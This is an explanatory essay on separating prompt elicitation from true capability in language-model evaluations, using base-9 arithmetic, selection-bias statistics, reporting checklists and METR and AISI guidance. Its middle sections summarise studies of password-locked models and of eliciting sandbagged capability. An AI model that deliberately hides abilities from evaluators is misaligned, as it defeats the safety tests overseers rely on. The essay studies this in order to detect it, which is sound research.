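
The comprehension check is less decisive than the table suggests. For the invented programming language ThonPy, the check requires the model to work out what a small piece of code does, such as print one letter of a short string. A model may fail because it misunderstood the new rule for numbering positions or because it is poor at tracing code, so the score can understate how well it understood the rule.

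A further test is to give the same prompt to other models. When Wu and colleagues turned the compass by 180 degrees and gave GPT-4 and PaLM-2 the same plain prompt, GPT-4 placed all the objects correctly in 6% of rooms and PaLM-2 in 93%. Over all six altered layouts, PaLM-2 averaged 70% and GPT-4 30%. The instructions were therefore clear enough for a model to follow, and the task was not too hard for the language models of the time. GPT-4's low score must have come from GPT-4 itself or from a poor fit between it and the prompt. Wu and colleagues suggest that the two models may have encountered different conditions in training.

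### Training frequency and the pull of the default

If a model used one general procedure for addition and took the base from the prompt, it would do no worse in rare bases than in common ones. The table shows the average plain-prompt scores reported by Wu and colleagues for each pair of bases, common (8 and 16) and rare (9 and 11).

| Model (early 2023) | Bases 8 and 16 | Bases 9 and 11 |
|---|---|---|
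| GPT-4 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Claude 1.3 | 27.4% | 3.4% |
| PaLM-2 | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.0% | 5.2% |

All four models did much better in the common bases, a pattern that Wu and colleagues describe as similar to memorisation. The researchers could not inspect the training data, so they used their own judgement about which bases are common in web text, but that judgement is hard to dispute for these bases.

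Worked examples weaken the pattern, so familiarity seems to matter most when the prompt gives the least help. GPT-4 did much better in base 8 than in base 9 however many examples the prompt included. Base 16 was level with base 9 after one example, fell behind it after two, and drew level again only after 16 examples. Its letter digits may explain the slow recovery.

The guitar results are much weaker evidence. In drop-D tuning, popular in metal, the guitarist lowers the lowest string from E to D. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 got 25.8% of drop-D chords right, its best result for an altered tuning. But it scored 24.2% when the next string went up from A to B instead, a difference of only two chords out of 120. The comparison with a tuning that raises the lowest string from E to F is more informative. This is a smaller change than drop-D, one semitone instead of two, but GPT-4 scored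 only 12.5%. The 13-point difference probably isn't due to chance, and it suggests that distance from the standard tuning doesn't determine the score.

A frequency effect is evidence against extra difficulty as the cause of the gap. But it can't be used to determine whether the model defaults too strongly to the familiar rule or knows the rare rule too weakly, because training text with a lot of decimal arithmetic and little in base 9 would produce both problems.

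The drawing task comes closer to separating them. Human annotators sorted the objects into those with a natural way up, such as a house, and those without one. When GPT-4 had to turn or flip the objects, its accuracy with the plain prompt fell from 72% in the ordinary condition to an average of 64% for objects without a natural way up, and from 90% to 48% for objects with one. Orientation counted towards the score only for objects with a natural way up, so the smaller drop reflects worse drawing, and most of the larger drop presumably reflects objects that faced the wrong way.

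GPT-4 understood the request to draw things upside down, since it put the extra line of the comprehension check in the right place 99% of the time. Yet when it had to draw objects that have a natural way up, it got only 45% of them right. Wu and colleagues show a house and a penguin that it left upright. We would expect these results if the model's default of drawing objects upright interfered with a rule it had understood.

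They also found that the default influenced answers to individual logic problems. All four models tended to be right more often when they judged more of the premises to be true, and when the conclusion's truth in the real world matched the correct answer. Neither factor should affect a system that reasons only from the premises.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. A tired person may garble a sentence without having lost any knowledge of grammar. Wu and colleagues apply this distinction to their own tasks. They accept that people might also do worse under altered rules in a fixed time, but hypothesise that people have the competence to adapt if given enough time to reason and revise. They did not test this on human participants.

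If people get time to show what they can do, models should get an equivalent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their test may not have given models enough opportunity to do so. They see worked examples as one way of providing more, and note that a sizeable gap remained. But examples provide information, whereas extra time lets a model check and correct its work. The coding agents of 2026 could do this, and it helped them far more than examples had helped the same model.

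Psychologists who study children face the same problem. A child who has the ability a test is meant to measure may still fail because the question is confusing or requires remembering too much. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) calls these extra challenges task demands and distinguishes them from difficulty. For example, using larger numbers makes an arithmetic test more difficult, while putting the same sum in a story changes its task demands.

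The researchers compared pairs of tests that target the same ability with higher or lower demands, using 13 open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. In analogy problems, for example, they either had the model write the answer or checked which of a fixed set of options it gave the highest probability. To test grammar, they either asked the model which of two sentences was more grammatical or compared the probabilities it assigned to the sentences.

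Models generally scored higher on the versions with lower demands, and smaller models benefited most. This difference by size was statistically clear for analogies and for predicting the last word of a passage, marginal for grammar, and not significant for trick questions. In one model tested at ten points during training, abilities also appeared earlier on the low-demand tests.

An altered prompt also requires the model to interpret an unusual instruction and keep applying it throughout the answer. A small model may therefore show a wide gap partly because it handles instructions badly, even if its arithmetic would transfer well. This makes it risky to compare gaps across models of different sizes.

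The trick questions show that an easier test format doesn't always help. In one, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. Larger models strongly preferred the tempting answers, even when they only had to choose between those and the right ones. Offering 43 and 44 as options for 25+18 in base 9 also wouldn't help a model that favours the decimal answer, 43. Offering 44 with wrong answers that no familiar rule produces, such as 46 and 52, might show whether the model knows more than we can tell from its usual reply.

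#### Is resisting the default part of the ability?

Hu and Frank list the need to inhibit a response among the demands that can mask a child's ability. Whether the same applies to base-9 addition depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Suppressing the decimal answer "13" after "5+8" is an extra demand if the evaluator is testing whether the model has a general procedure for adding columns, and a fair test would reduce it. But it is the ability being tested if the evaluator wants to know whether the model will follow an unusual rule when told to.

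A common philosophical analysis of ability raises the same issue, since it holds that people can do something if they would succeed when they tried. A language model may not try in any ordinary sense, but one can check whether its answers depend on the right features of the task. The answer should change when 25+18 becomes 25+17 but stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. For an altered task, one can also change the base. If a model answers 43 to 25+18 whether the prompt specifies base 9 or base 11, it is doing decimal addition.

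On this analysis, the evaluator would set those items aside and measure accuracy on the rest. A model that added in decimal three-quarters of the time and got the rest of the sums right would count as able to add in base 9. That is a reasonable conclusion about its arithmetic, but it leaves out the error that the altered condition was designed to detect. The conclusion also becomes unreliable if few items remain.

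#### How likely is a perfect prompt?

Wu and colleagues doubt that any prompt would close the gap completely, because the gap appeared in every task even though the prompts differed, and worked examples only reduced it.

These reasons support a modest prediction about prompts like the ones the researchers tried. They used only a few prompts for each task and left more advanced methods to later work. Their data also include an exception, since 16 examples closed the gap in base 8. It is still unknown whether any prompt would close it in base 9 for that model.

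### When "cannot" becomes untestable

One objection to this caution is that if an evaluator can always blame a failure on the prompt, no result could show that a model lacks an ability, and claims of hidden competence become meaningless. No number of failures would refute the claim that a model could do a task with the right prompt, even though a single success would refute the claim that it can't.

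An unrestricted search also makes success too easy, because the prompt "Reply with 44" gets the right answer to 25+18 in base 9 from almost any model. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, therefore say that a model has a capability if it does the task well under some "reasonable" prompt, one that doesn't effectively supply the capability. To test whether a model can translate French words, for example, an evaluator may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. The researchers admit that it is still hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because a good prompt may exist that nobody has found.

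For base-9 addition, a reasonable prompt can come close to being a dictionary of digit sums. There are only 45 different pairs of digits, and 16 two-digit examples can cover up to 32 of them. The rule library of Zhu and colleagues goes further and lists most of the single-digit sums. That makes it a dictionary in a test of whether GPT-4 knows how to add two digits in base 9, but a fair part of a test of whether GPT-4 can carry out column addition when given a table of sums. "Can add in base 9" could mean either, so anyone making that claim has to specify what the prompt may supply.

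A definition of capability must also require reliability, because a program that picks tokens at random has some chance of answering any addition question correctly even though it cannot add. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore defines capability through the probability $P(q)$ that a model solves question $q$ within a fixed computing budget. If $P(q)$ is below a tiny threshold $\epsilon$, success is practically impossible. If it is at least $\delta$, the model can solve the question reliably. In between, the model solves the question only occasionally.

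The budget matters because extra attempts can turn a rare success into a frequent one. With independent attempts, the probability of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1 - P(q))^k.$$

A model that solves a question 1% of the time has a 99.8% chance of solving it at least once in 640 tries. If it solves the question one time in 100,000, that chance is 0.6%. Retries help in practice only if something, such as a test suite, can identify the correct attempt.

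These restrictions make "cannot" an ordinary empirical claim. An evaluator might claim that a model can't exceed 95% accuracy on two-digit base-9 sums with at most 16 examples, no tools and one attempt. A single prompt that got the model above 95% under those conditions could refute this. Experiments can't prove the claim for every such prompt, but it gains support as capable people look for a counterexample and fail.

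### Further training as a stronger probe

People find prompts that suit a given model largely by trial and error. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights directly to make correct answers more likely, so it can bring out behaviour that no known prompt produces. If a model still fails in base 9 after training on a good set of base-9 sums, a poor prompt is no longer a convincing explanation.

Success after fine-tuning may mean that the training revealed an ability the model already had, or that it taught the model a new one. The difference matters a great deal to someone asking why the original model failed, but hardly matters to someone asking what a user with access to the weights could do, because that user could run the same training.

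When a small amount of training data is enough to improve a model's performance, that is one sign that the model already had the ability. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that fine-tuning tends to change a relevant existing ability only minimally. The change was often so localised that removing a few weights or neurons made the original ability available again. When a model seemed to have lost an ability through fine-tuning, a little training on some of its earlier data restored it. A model can therefore perform poorly after a round of training even though the ability remains nearly intact.

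Fast learning still does not prove that a model already had the ability. The small models that Zhao and colleagues studied needed only a tiny share of new examples to learn a combination of letter operations, because they already knew the separate operations. A model that knows decimal arithmetic could learn base 9 almost as quickly, since the new rule is to carry at nine.

As one control, the evaluator can train the model on sums that never contain the digit 7 and then test it on sums that do. If accuracy is just as high, the training did not teach the digit pairs containing 7 one by one, though it may still have taught the model when to carry. A second control is to give the same training to a comparable model that lacks the ability. If both models improve at the same rate, the training is probably teaching the task, but if the original model learns much faster, it probably had a head start.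 It is hard to find a comparable model for a commercial one, because nobody outside the company knows what the commercial model has learned.

Unlike other probes, reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it can only strengthen correct answers that the model already produces now and then. If the model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, then 640 attempts will usually include no correct answer to reward. Reinforcement learning may therefore fail because correct answers were too rare at the start, even if a suitable prompt would have made them common.

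### Models with abilities hidden on purpose

To learn how often fine-tuning misses an ability, researchers need models whose abilities they know in advance. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by hiding skills in open models of about seven billion parameters. In ordinary tests, these models did about as badly as a much weaker one. The researchers then tried to recover the skills by training, without using what they knew about how the skills were hidden. The main tasks were writing programs, solving maths problems, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions.

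When answers were long, as in programming and maths, training on a single good demonstration of a correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. When the task was to explain errors, accuracy stayed clearly below the known maximum. Greenblatt and colleagues think the models could not imitate the reference explanations well, since the models recovered almost all of the hidden performance when the demonstrations came from a model more similar to them.

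Performance also recovered on problems outside the demonstrations. Training on one part of the maths set restored performance on the others, and training on either maths or programming restored skill in both. A handful of examples would be unlikely to have such wide effects if fine-tuning were teaching these skills from nothing.

Poor demonstrations were much less effective. When a weaker model wrote the solutions, accuracy rose above the weaker model's level but often remained far below what the model being trained could do, and more demonstrations did not close this gap. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining errors, but only when the model's visible behaviour included some correct answers. It did worse in maths, where the visible behaviour was very weak.

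In the formula for repeated failures, the chance of missing an ability is small when training uses good demonstrations and much larger when it doesn't. Good demonstrations are easy to produce for altered arithmetic, because a short program can write any number of correct base-9 sums with full working. If a model still failed after training on them, that would be strong evidence of a real limit. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning is less dependable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people demonstrating the task.

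These experiments probably make recovery look easier than it would be in other cases. The researchers had trained the models to be good at each task before hiding the skill, which may have made it easier to recover. In a toy experiment, models that had the skill hidden from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to recover it as models that had it hidden later. The study also provides little evidence about prompting, because Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to make their models resist clever prompts. It does not measure what a model could gain from tools either, and tools made the largest difference in the unfamiliar programming languages.

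The training method also matters. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights with a more targeted method, using 4, 8 or 16 demonstrations. The targeted method recovered more of the suppressed ability in nearly all comparisons. On the open model Mistral-24B, it did better with 4 demonstrations than full fine-tuning did with 16. Results from full fine-tuning also varied more between repeated trials, so a single failed run is weak evidence that the ability is absent.

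Training on demonstrations may be unable to bring out some abilities. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model might do best with strategies that no human would use, in which case imitating human solutions could hold it back. The article calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". The Brainfuck results give a small example. The strongest agents mostly abandoned writing Brainfuck by hand, so an evaluator who fine-tuned a model on hand-written Brainfuck would have trained it in the wrong method for matching them.

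## How to test and report elicitation and capability separately

An evaluator who gives a model one prompt and reports one score has measured the model and the prompt together. To separate them, the evaluator has to vary the prompt, the tools and the condition independently and publish all the results. For base-9 addition, the procedure would run as follows:

1. Write down the claim before testing, including the model, the accuracy that would refute the claim, and the prompts, tools and attempts allowed.
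2. Make comparable items for base 9 and base 10, and divide each set into development items for choosing prompts and test items for the final scores.
3. Try every prompting method in both bases.
4. Spend equal effort on both bases. If base 9 gets ten prompts, base 10 gets ten too, with the same limits and the same repairs to failed runs.
5. Choose the best prompt for each base on the development items, then run it once on the test items.
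6. Add a comprehension check, a version with tools and, where possible, a version of the model fine-tuned on correct solutions.
7. Report every score with its interval, the average over prompts, the best set-up for each base, and the budget.

The first step stops an evaluator from searching for better prompts only until the result looks right. *PROMPT* (2026), a protocol for testing the prompts of clinical AI systems, is stricter than most such protocols. It fixes the prompts, test materials, correct answers, random seeds, hypotheses and decision rules before the first call to the model, and it also requires blinded scoring. It aims to find out which components of a prompt help, do nothing or do harm. The same approach could show whether the 16 base-9 examples given to GPT-4 helped because of their layout, their digit sums or their statement of the carrying rule.

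Equal effort is hard to define because a token limit that is high enough for a familiar task may cut off the altered one, for which models such as o1-preview can need more tokens. Testers can raise the limit until a further increase makes no difference in either condition. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete, includes a check of this kind. The researcher worried that Claude Opus 4.5 had too few tokens because the model's results had not clearly levelled off, and so repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, four times as many. The preliminary estimate barely changed.

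The evaluator's time counts as effort too. An evaluator who reads the wrong base-9 answers and rewrites the prompt to prevent them, but doesn't do the same for the familiar task, has tuned the prompt only for the altered task. This makes little difference for two-digit decimal sums, where GPT-4 already had a perfect score, but it could matter a great deal for chess or guitar chords, where the score on the familiar task had room to rise.

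### The best of ten equally good prompts

Suppose that ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 50% and that an evaluator tries each of them on 100 items. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, so some prompts will look better than others by luck. On average, the highest score will be about 58%. With $k$ prompts of true accuracy $A$ and $n$ items each, the expected best score is approximately

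$$A + c_k\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

where $c_k$ is the expected value of the largest of $k$ draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two prompts, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty.

The formula assumes that the prompts' errors are independent. Ten prompts tested on the same 100 items will tend to fail on the same ones, which reduces the inflation. If their answers have a correlation of $r$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. At a correlation of 0.5, the best prompt would score about 55%.

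An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't solve the problem. If errors are independent, the winner will score 60% or more about a quarter of the time, and the interval around such a score excludes the true value of 50%.

Suppose that a model's true accuracy is 70% in the default condition and 50% in the altered one, whichever of the ten prompts it gets. The true gap is then 20 points for every prompt. The table shows the scores an evaluator should expect with 100 items per prompt and independent errors.

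| Procedure | Default | Altered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt in each condition | 70% | 50% | 20 |
| One prompt in the default condition, best of ten in the altered one | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| Best of ten in both conditions | 77% | 58% | 19 |
| Best of ten in both conditions, scored again on new items | 70% | 50% | 20 |

Tuning prompts only on the altered condition makes the gap appear 8 points narrower, even though no prompt had any effect. This mistake is easy to make because a researcher who has found a gap tends to look for prompts that raise the low score and has little reason to try to raise the high one.

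Tuning both conditions equally removes most of the error in this example, but it works less well when accuracy is already close to 100%. If the true default accuracy were 95%, the best of ten prompts would score about 98%. The score on the altered task would still rise from 50% to 58%, so the gap would appear to shrink from 45 points to 40. Scoring the chosen prompts on new items removes the error in both cases.

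Testing on new items can't correct for choosing the wrong prompt. Suppose one of ten prompts has a true accuracy of 60% and the other nine 50%. With 100 development items per prompt, the best prompt scores highest only about two times in three. With 400 items, it nearly always does. A small development set can therefore leave a model under-elicited even when a good prompt is among those tried.

### When prompts really differ

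Real prompts are rarely equally good. In the coin-flip task of Kojima and colleagues, two wordings produced results 41 points apart. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites two later studies of such effects. Sclar and colleagues (2024) examined how sensitive models are to irrelevant features of a prompt's design. Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) found that the ranking of leading models in mathematical reasoning can change with the prompt format, sampling settings, random seed and hardware. Evaluations of AI systems' values can also give very different results depending on simple features of the experiment, according to *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025).

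To estimate how much prompts really differ, an evaluator can subtract the variation due to chance. If ten prompts have scores with a standard deviation of 12 points, and sampling error alone would produce 5, the standard deviation of their true accuracies is about

$$\sqrt{12^2 - 5^2} \approx 11 \text{ points.}$$

This calculation again assumes that each prompt gets its own random sample of items. If the estimate is large, a score from a single prompt is weak evidence about the model, however many items the test contains.

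### Reporting the whole grid

The GPT-4 addition scores that Wu and colleagues published in 2023 fill part of such a grid. The brackets show 95% Wilson intervals, assuming 1,000 sums per score.

| Method | Base 10 | Base 9 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 100.0% (99.6–100) | 23.4% (20.9–26.1) | 76.6 |
| Step by step | 98.2% (97.2–98.9) | 38.6% (35.6–41.7) | 59.6 |
| 16 worked examples | 99.9% (99.4–100) | 88.4% (86.3–90.2) | 11.5 |
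| Tools | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown |
| Fine-tuning | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown |
| Average of the three methods | 99% | 50% | 49 |
| Best method for each base | 100.0% | 88.4% | 11.6 |

The average gap is four times the gap between the best scores. The average is the expected gap for a method picked at random from the list, so it depends on which methods are listed. Adding the prompt with eight examples, which scored 100.0% and 85.8%, would lower the average gap from 49 points to 40 without any change in the model. Selecting the best scores could favor lucky results, but this is a minor concern here because accuracy in base 9 rose steadily with the number of examples.

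The report should also include the two empty rows. Without them, a reader might think that 11.6 points is the gap that remains after every reasonable attempt to close it, when Wu and colleagues had tried only prompts. The budget should cover the number of prompts tried, the tokens and attempts allowed for each item, the money spent, and the hours people spent improving the set-up.

### Wording the conclusion

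A careful grid is of little use if the conclusion drops the conditions. Take this sentence about one of the esoteric programming languages:

> AI can't program in Whitespace.

The evidence in *EsoLang-Bench* supports a narrower claim:

In tests published in 2026, GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting solved none of 80 Whitespace problems under any of five prompting strategies. The prompts described the language. Under the most generous strategies, the model could submit six programs per problem for scoring, with feedback on each, and use up to 32,000 tokens per reply, but it could not run code on inputs of its own.

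The same model solved all 80 problems as a coding agent, which makes the first sentence false but doesn't contradict the longer version. A complete statement would also give the exact model identifier and the dates of the runs, since companies update models without changing the name users see.

### How often papers give these details

Gringras and Salahshoor measured how often research papers leave out such details. They collected 112,303 records covering January 2022 to the start of April 2026 from OpenAlex, a research catalogue, and kept 18,574 papers that tested a named language model on an applied task in fields such as medicine, law and education. DeepSeek's V4-Flash, a language model, extracted the data from titles and abstracts. It also read the full text of the 4,766 papers that the researchers could retrieve in machine-readable form.

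| Detail | Share of full texts that give it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on, for models with a reasoning mode | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools, for models that can use them | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applies to the model | 1.2% |

Only 111 of 524 papers (21%, with a 95% interval from 18% to 25%) reported whether the model reasoned before answering, and only 2.2% of abstracts did. This omission is serious for anyone interested in step-by-step reasoning, because the reader can't tell whether a low score came from a model that reasoned at length or one that answered at once.

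Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. The odds of such a claim rose by 23% with each year of publication.

The models also tended to be out of date. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, the strongest model in the median paper scored 10.45 points below the best model available at the time of testing. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 is roughly 8 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same index. The size of this lag is uncertain because most papers gave no test date, and the researchers usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Under other assumptions, the median lag ranged from 3.8 to 14.8 points. In the 746 papers that stated a date and had a model with a score on the index, the median lag was 3.5 points.

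In the audit, the models tested in papers with negative conclusions were not significantly further behind the best available model than those tested in papers with positive conclusions. This does not support the idea that negative findings come from testing weaker models.

Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how several limitations could add up. They start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and apply nine downgrades, such as weaker reasoning and fewer tools, to arrive at about 10%. The arithmetic is sound, since even nine independent losses of a tenth each would leave only 39% of the original score. But the example is weak evidence about elicitation, because six of the nine steps are estimates and the three that use measured scores each also switch to an older model.

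#### A checklist of 13 items

As a remedy, they propose a checklist called VERSIO-AI, now in version 1.2. A paper that follows it reports:

1. the exact version of the model;
2. the provider and the means of access;
3. the dates of access or evaluation;
4. the model's tier within its family, and the reason for choosing that tier;
5. whether the claim concerns the best available AI, AI in ordinary use or one tier of model;
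6. any comparison, such as a human baseline or another model, with its type and version;
7. whether reasoning was on;
8. the reasoning effort or thinking budget;
9. tools and access to outside information;
10. the surrounding software, any agent framework and the structure of multi-turn exchanges;
11. the prompting strategy;
12. the sampling settings and the number of runs per item;
13. how well the conclusion matches the evidence, with caveats suited to a positive or negative result.

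Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject without review any paper that lacks item 1, 5 or 7 of the checklist. Reporting all three takes about two sentences. The checklist's separate specification names items 1 and 3 instead, and the two authors have not yet resolved the conflict.

The checklist would have prevented the sentence about Whitespace, but not a false narrowing of the gap. None of its 13 items covers how many prompts the researchers tried, whether they chose the prompts using separate questions, or whether they put equal effort into both conditions. A paper could satisfy the whole list and still report the 8-point improvement from ten useless prompts. For tests of altered tasks, the checklist needs at least those three additions.

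The audit checks whether a paper describes its set-up, so a bad prompt passes if it is fully described. The researchers did not rerun any of the tests, and they say they can't tell whether a better model or set-up would change any paper's conclusion. They had full texts for only about a quarter of the papers, with medicine and education overrepresented. In two topic areas they checked, their keyword search had found roughly 60% of the relevant papers.

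The 52.5% estimate depends on a correction for the extraction model's errors, based on 231 papers that the two authors labelled. A language model directed by one of them settled their disagreements. Using one author's labels alone would give 50.2%, and using the other's would give 58.6%. The measure also treats all general claims alike, whether they rest on many leading models or a single weak one. Even allowing for these problems, 21.2% could not plausibly count as good reporting.

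### Guidance from METR and the UK AI Security Institute

Organisations that test models for dangerous capabilities have written more detailed guidance on elicitation. In an example protocol for such tests, METR (2024) warns that results can easily mislead unless testers deliberately try to elicit the model's capabilities, and that much stronger capabilities may remain hidden even after some effort. In guidelines from the same month, METR (2024) says the score should represent what the model could do with a plausible amount of further improvement, including fine-tuning and better tools.

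Evaluators first give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, and the best software available. At a minimum, it must be able to reason step by step, use a command line and manage long tasks. They then work through a development set of tasks, sort the failures by cause and fix what they can before the final test. METR distinguishes three kinds of failure:

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
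|---|---|---|
| Spurious: unrelated to the underlying skill, with an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks | A bug cuts off the instructions | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult concept | Leave it in the score, after trying to fix such failures on the development set |
| Trade-off: easy to fix on one task, but the fix may cause harm on others | The model checks every step and runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or leave it after reasonable work on the development set |

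METR lists failure to follow simple formatting as spurious, so most of the zero scores in Whitespace would probably not count as evidence of inability. How to classify a wrong base-9 answer to 25+18 depends on whether the model had Python. METR's scheme treats doing arithmetic without code as a trade-off when code is available, but treats difficulty with mental arithmetic that the model can't avoid as a real failure.

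Repairing spurious failures can bias a measured gap, just as prompt selection can. If evaluators fix or excuse these failures in the altered condition but leave similar ones in the default condition, the gap will look smaller than it is. Counting a failed run as a success assumes that the model would have got everything else right, so rerunning the item is safer.

METR recommends several checks on the evaluators. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set may mean that they fitted the set-up too closely to the development tasks. A third party can read the transcripts to confirm that the remaining failures were handled properly. METR also wants the evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to do so. The evaluators can also try the whole procedure on a model with a known hidden skill, such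 as the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation by these rules, and calls the rules "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, summarises a checklist it introduced for its own teams in July 2025. Under the checklist, researchers set a suitable baseline, specify the type of analysis, run a pilot study and prevent test data from leaking into training. They report both positive and negative results, so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts. They also look for obvious failures, check that the model has appropriate tools and try all the prompting techniques that might help, including chain-of-thought.

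Trying every prompting technique protects against under-elicitation, but it worsens selection bias, because the expected inflation of the best score grows with every prompt tried. Thorough prompting, which AISI recommends, therefore needs separate test items for the final score. Elicitation can have a large effect, as in research cited by AISI where it improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

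AISI also relates elicitation to the people who might misuse a model, who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. This helps evaluators decide which prompts are reasonable. A test of what a novice could do might allow simple prompts and public tools, while a test of what a well-funded group could do would have to include fine-tuning and complex agent software.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for developers' published reports on tests of chemical and biological capabilities. In its sample text, a developer tests the elicitation on a representative subset of items, reads the transcripts for spurious failures, and then varies the prompts. Developers may omit sensitive details, but if they do, an outside party should confirm that the elicitation was rigorous.

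The sample text also mentions generating five responses per question and keeping the highest-scoring one. That is a reasonable measure of risk if a user could recognise the best response. But if the evaluator uses the answer key to choose it, a model that guesses at random on four-option questions will score about 76%, because it has five chances to be right. A report that gives such a score should also give the one-attempt score and the score that guessing would produce.

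#### Developers' own frameworks

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. California now requires large developers to publish one, and companies can show compliance with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to submit one to the EU AI Office.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) rated all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk analysis and evaluation was 17%. A company that adopted the best competitor's practice on each criterion would have scored only 39% in that area, the lowest such ceiling of the four areas rated.

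These scores cover much more than elicitation, including how much risk a company will accept. They also reflect written commitments, and a company may test more thoroughly than it promises. But Stelling and colleagues found that vague wording often makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept a commitment. A promise to test a model's full capabilities is hard to check unless it specifies the tools, training and budget.

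### Safety tests and claims of general reasoning

In a safety test, a score that is too low is usually more dangerous than one that is too high. A developer may release a model because it failed a test under a poor prompt, and users will then try far more prompts than the evaluators did. It therefore makes sense to use the best set-up, allow repeated attempts and include fine-tuning if someone might obtain the weights. Familiar items are less of a problem if the test covers the dangerous knowledge itself, because a model that has memorised how to make a toxic agent can pass on the instructions even if it could not have worked them out.

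Memorisation distorts a safety test when its tasks are meant to represent other work. If a model has seen the solution to a hacking exercise, its success is weak evidence of how it would do against a new target. METR therefore tells developers not to train models on solutions to the test tasks. It also wants specific evidence of memorisation, such as long verbatim quotation, before evaluators exclude a task on which the model did well. Otherwise, evaluators could dismiss a real danger as recall.

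Familiar test items are the main threat to a claim that a model reasons in a general way. No improvement to the decimal prompt could have revealed GPT-4's weakness in base 9. Testing such a claim requires altered rules, comprehension checks and items that are unlikely to be in the training data. Poor elicitation would only understate the model's ability. The opposite claim, that a model lacks general reasoning, requires as much work on elicitation as a safety test does.

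Which result in the table matters most therefore depends on the purpose of the test. If the purpose is to learn whether a user could get correct base-9 sums from GPT-4, the 88.4% with 16 examples matters most, and the empty row for tools is the most worrying part of the table. The 23.4% matters most to someone who wants to know whether GPT-4 applied its addition skill to a new base from an instruction alone.
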